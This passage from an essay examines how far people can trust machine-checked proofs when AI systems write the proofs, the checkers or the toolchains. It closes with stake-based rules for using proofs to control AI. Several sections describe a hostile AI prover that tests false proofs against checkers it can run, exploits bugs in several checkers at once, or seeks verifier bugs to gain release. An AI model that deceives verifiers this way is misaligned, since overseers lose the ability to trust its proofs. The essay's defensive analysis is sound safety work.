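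When only AI vouches for an AI-written checker, the dependence remains circular. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, since they may make different mistakes, but nobody outside can inspect how a model reached its conclusion. A signed statement from an AI system that it has checked a proof doesn't help. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) rejected an early proposal to certify theorems cryptographically, because a checker can accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it.

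An AI-built checker that nobody trusts can still be useful as a veto. If people accept a proof only when both their own checker and the AI-built one accept it, the AI-built one can block proofs but cannot get one accepted that their own checker rejects. A blocked proof could matter if it showed that an AI system was unsafe, so people should investigate every veto instead of automatically rejecting the proof.

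### The arithmetic of two checkers

If two checkers each have a 0.01 chance of wrongly accepting a false proof, and their failures are independent, the chance that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both, such as an ambiguous rule that both programmers misread. Both checkers fail from the shared cause with probability 0.001. The remaining failures have probability 0.009 for each checker and coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total probability that both fail is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the figure for independent checkers.

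| Checkers | All failures independent | A tenth share a cause | A hundredth share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

A third checker barely helps when a tenth of failures share a cause that affects all three. Making two checkers less alike helps far more, for example by having them written for different logics by people who have never seen each other's code. A tenth is not too high a figure for Lean, since nanoda shared at least one of the eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer of 2026. But eight bugs are too few for a reliable estimate.

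These averages apply to false proofs that turn up by chance. A prover that can run both checkers on its own machine can discard every attempt that fails and submit one that both accept. If each attempt independently has a 0.0001 chance of passing both, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts passes is 1 - 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If the chance is 0.0011, about 1,000 attempts give a similar probability.

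A skilled prover doesn't need to guess at random either. If it knows one bug in each of two checkers, it can exploit both in a single proof, as in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The risk then depends on how likely the prover is to know a usable bug in each checker. If that chance is 0.5 for every checker, independently, the prover can fool two checkers with probability 0.25 and five with probability 0.03. Adding checkers still helps, but much less than one would expect from the averages.

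Pollack makes a related point about proofs that rely on coin tosses. A reader who tosses the coins can believe such a proof, but someone who sees only a written record can't, because the prover may have faked the tosses. In the same way, people gain more from a checker that the prover could not test against. They might write a small one and keep it private, or pick one at random from a large collection after the prover submits its proof. Wheeler suggests something similar for compilers.

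A private checker loses its value if the prover can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.01 chance of getting a false proof accepted, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it, people should find out why before accepting anything more from that prover.

### Does the regress ever end?

A checker must itself be checked, as must whatever checks it, and DeMillo and Lipton hold that this never ends. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing its proof. They wrote that nobody can do this with a long formal verification, so people believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They were wrong to predict that a verifier for real software would never print "VERIFIED", as the proofs of CompCert and seL4 have since shown.

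DeMillo and Lipton made the regress argument explicitly in November 2026, after OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs. They argue that a reader of those proofs has to trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They cite Thompson's argument that hidden changes can survive in a compiler, and conclude that software only makes the chain of human trust harder to see.

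Part of this list is wrong. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning once a kernel has checked the proof, and the translation matters only where it affects the statement. They also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, although the two bugs were unrelated.

Their warning about a "Single Point of Collapse" is stronger. As more results depend on the same library, one undetected false lemma could undermine all of them. Formal libraries have an advantage over ordinary mathematics, because after developers repair a kernel, a computer can recheck the whole library in hours and list every proof that fails. But somebody has to find the bug first, and rechecking can't undo decisions people have already made.

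Defenders of small kernels think the regress ends in a program that a person can read. Pollack agreed with the 1979 paper that belief in a proof depends on a social process, but argued that formal proofs are subject to it too. Readers can examine the checker instead of the proof, experts can referee the checker, and anyone can recheck the proof with a different checker. He reports a remark by J Moore, a developer of an early prover called NQTHM, that shows why the checker's size matters. Moore said that for a time a sceptic would have done better to read every proof NQTHM had checked than to read its code, because the code was longer.

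Pollack conceded that this works only for the top layer. People could verify the compiler and the processor too, but that proof would be too long to read, so they would need a trusted checker for it. He wrote that this "cannot be well founded", though a very simple computer that people could understand directly might avoid the problem. The 357-byte program at the start of Guix's build chain is a step in that direction, but it still runs on a modern processor.

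In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) gave two answers to the regress of verifying the verifier. A verifier is a single program, so people can put a lot of work into it. It can also check a proof of its own correctness, though he admitted this is not conclusive. He thought a bug was unlikely to make a verifier wrongly accept that proof in particular. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but somebody who planted a bug might want that effect.

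The social process that DeMillo and Lipton defend has no firmer foundation. Their 1979 paper mentions a false proof of the four colour theorem that stood for eleven years. It also describes two teams of topologists who reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in either proof. A third team's proof eventually supported one side, serving as another independent check, much as a second checker does for a Lean user.

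DeMillo and Lipton are right that every chain of trust ends in an assumption, but some assumptions are much safer than others. Someone who trusts a 300-line checker they have read, running on a processor made before the AI system existed, might be wrong, but the AI system can't have caused their mistake. It can influence the checker only through the proof it submits. If only AI has examined the checker, the AI system may have influenced everything they rely on. A chain of trust that ends outside the AI system's influence is therefore better, even if it is longer.

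### Proposals that rest AI safety on proofs

Some researchers want to use AI-written proofs to control powerful AI systems. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should build such systems to provably meet human-specified requirements, which they call the only path to guaranteed control. They expect AI to make the necessary verification feasible soon. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

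The certificate is easier to defend than the world model, because AI can write it and a small human-built program can check it. McCarthy's example of a program that controls airport landings shows why the world model is harder. Whether the program gives the right instructions for each input is a purely mathematical question, but whether the aircraft land safely also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who obey. McCarthy thought a proof could cover those too, but only within a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

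Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems far too complicated to model. The xv6 project partly supports him, since its models covered only a small computer and tests still exposed dozens of discrepancies. A useful model of a city or a human body would be vastly larger, and AI would probably have to write most of it. If nobody could judge that model, the proposal would become the arrangement in which AI writes both sides.

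Miranda is more optimistic and thinks mathematics could express most of what people care about, even love. That may be true in principle, but somebody would still have to recognise when a definition was wrong.

Narrow guarantees avoid much of this difficulty. A proof that a laboratory machine's software will refuse any order without two valid signatures needs a model of the software and the processor, but not of biology. The proposals are credible for requirements of this kind, but much less so for a general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm. The proposals also give AI systems a strong reason to look for bugs in the verifier, since passing it may be a condition for release.

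### Rules for low, high and extreme stakes

How much AI help is acceptable depends on how much harm a false acceptance would do and whether anyone could undo it. The stakes are low for an ordinary lemma or a hobby program. They are high for a cryptographic library or a famous theorem, where a mistake could be repaired but might first harm many people or waste years of work. They are extreme when a single false acceptance could be irreversible and the prover may be trying to deceive, as when people use a proof to decide whether to give a more capable AI system control of something dangerous.

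| AI help | Low stakes | High stakes | Extreme stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | Yes | Yes, with an isolated build | Yes, delivered as plain text |
| Reviewing code and definitions | Yes | Yes, in addition to human readers | The same, with models from other developers than the prover's |
| Writing a checker | Yes | Yes, if a human-built kernel has checked its correctness proof and people have approved its specification | Only as a veto |
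| Writing statements and definitions | Yes, if a person reads the main statement | Yes, if named people approve every definition the statement uses | Only definitions that appear in proofs |
| Writing the compiler and operating system | Yes | Yes, if separate toolchains give the same verdict | Not for the deciding check |

For low stakes, a current proof assistant is enough. Most mistakes will be accidental, and people can correct them later.

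For high stakes, people should use at least two checkers by different authors, one of them human-written. The smallest AI-free package in the budget includes two checkers and would cost about $70,000 to $590,000 at the rates that the seL4 papers imply. Adding it to an existing checker lowers the chance of accepting an average false proof from 0.01 to about 0.001 if a tenth of failures share a cause. For a single decision, the package then pays for itself if a false acceptance would cost more than about $8 million to $65 million, which gives a rough threshold for high stakes.

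If a hostile prover has a 50% chance of being able to exploit a bug in each checker, the package lowers the risk from 50% to 12.5%. The potential loss needed to justify its cost is then only about $190,000 to $1.6 million. The probabilities are illustrative, but the package is worth buying at a much smaller potential loss when the prover is hostile.

For extreme stakes, the deciding check should be a small hand-written checker for a simple logic, which the prover has never been able to test against. People should write the statement to be proved themselves, because their mistakes are at least not chosen to suit the prover. They should run the checker on a machine and compiler from before AI coding tools, or on a bootstrapped system, and let AI systems search the checker for bugs beforehand. To keep the checker private, they have to run that search on isolated machines and erase the models'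 records afterwards. Any disagreement between checkers should stop the process until a person has explained it.

A proof that passes all this should not be the only safeguard. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its other protections, so any failure is enormous. Their example was a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected people to verify every program. People who give an AI system new powers because of a proof should grant them in stages, keep monitoring the system, and retain a way to withdraw the powers that doesn't depend on the proof being right.
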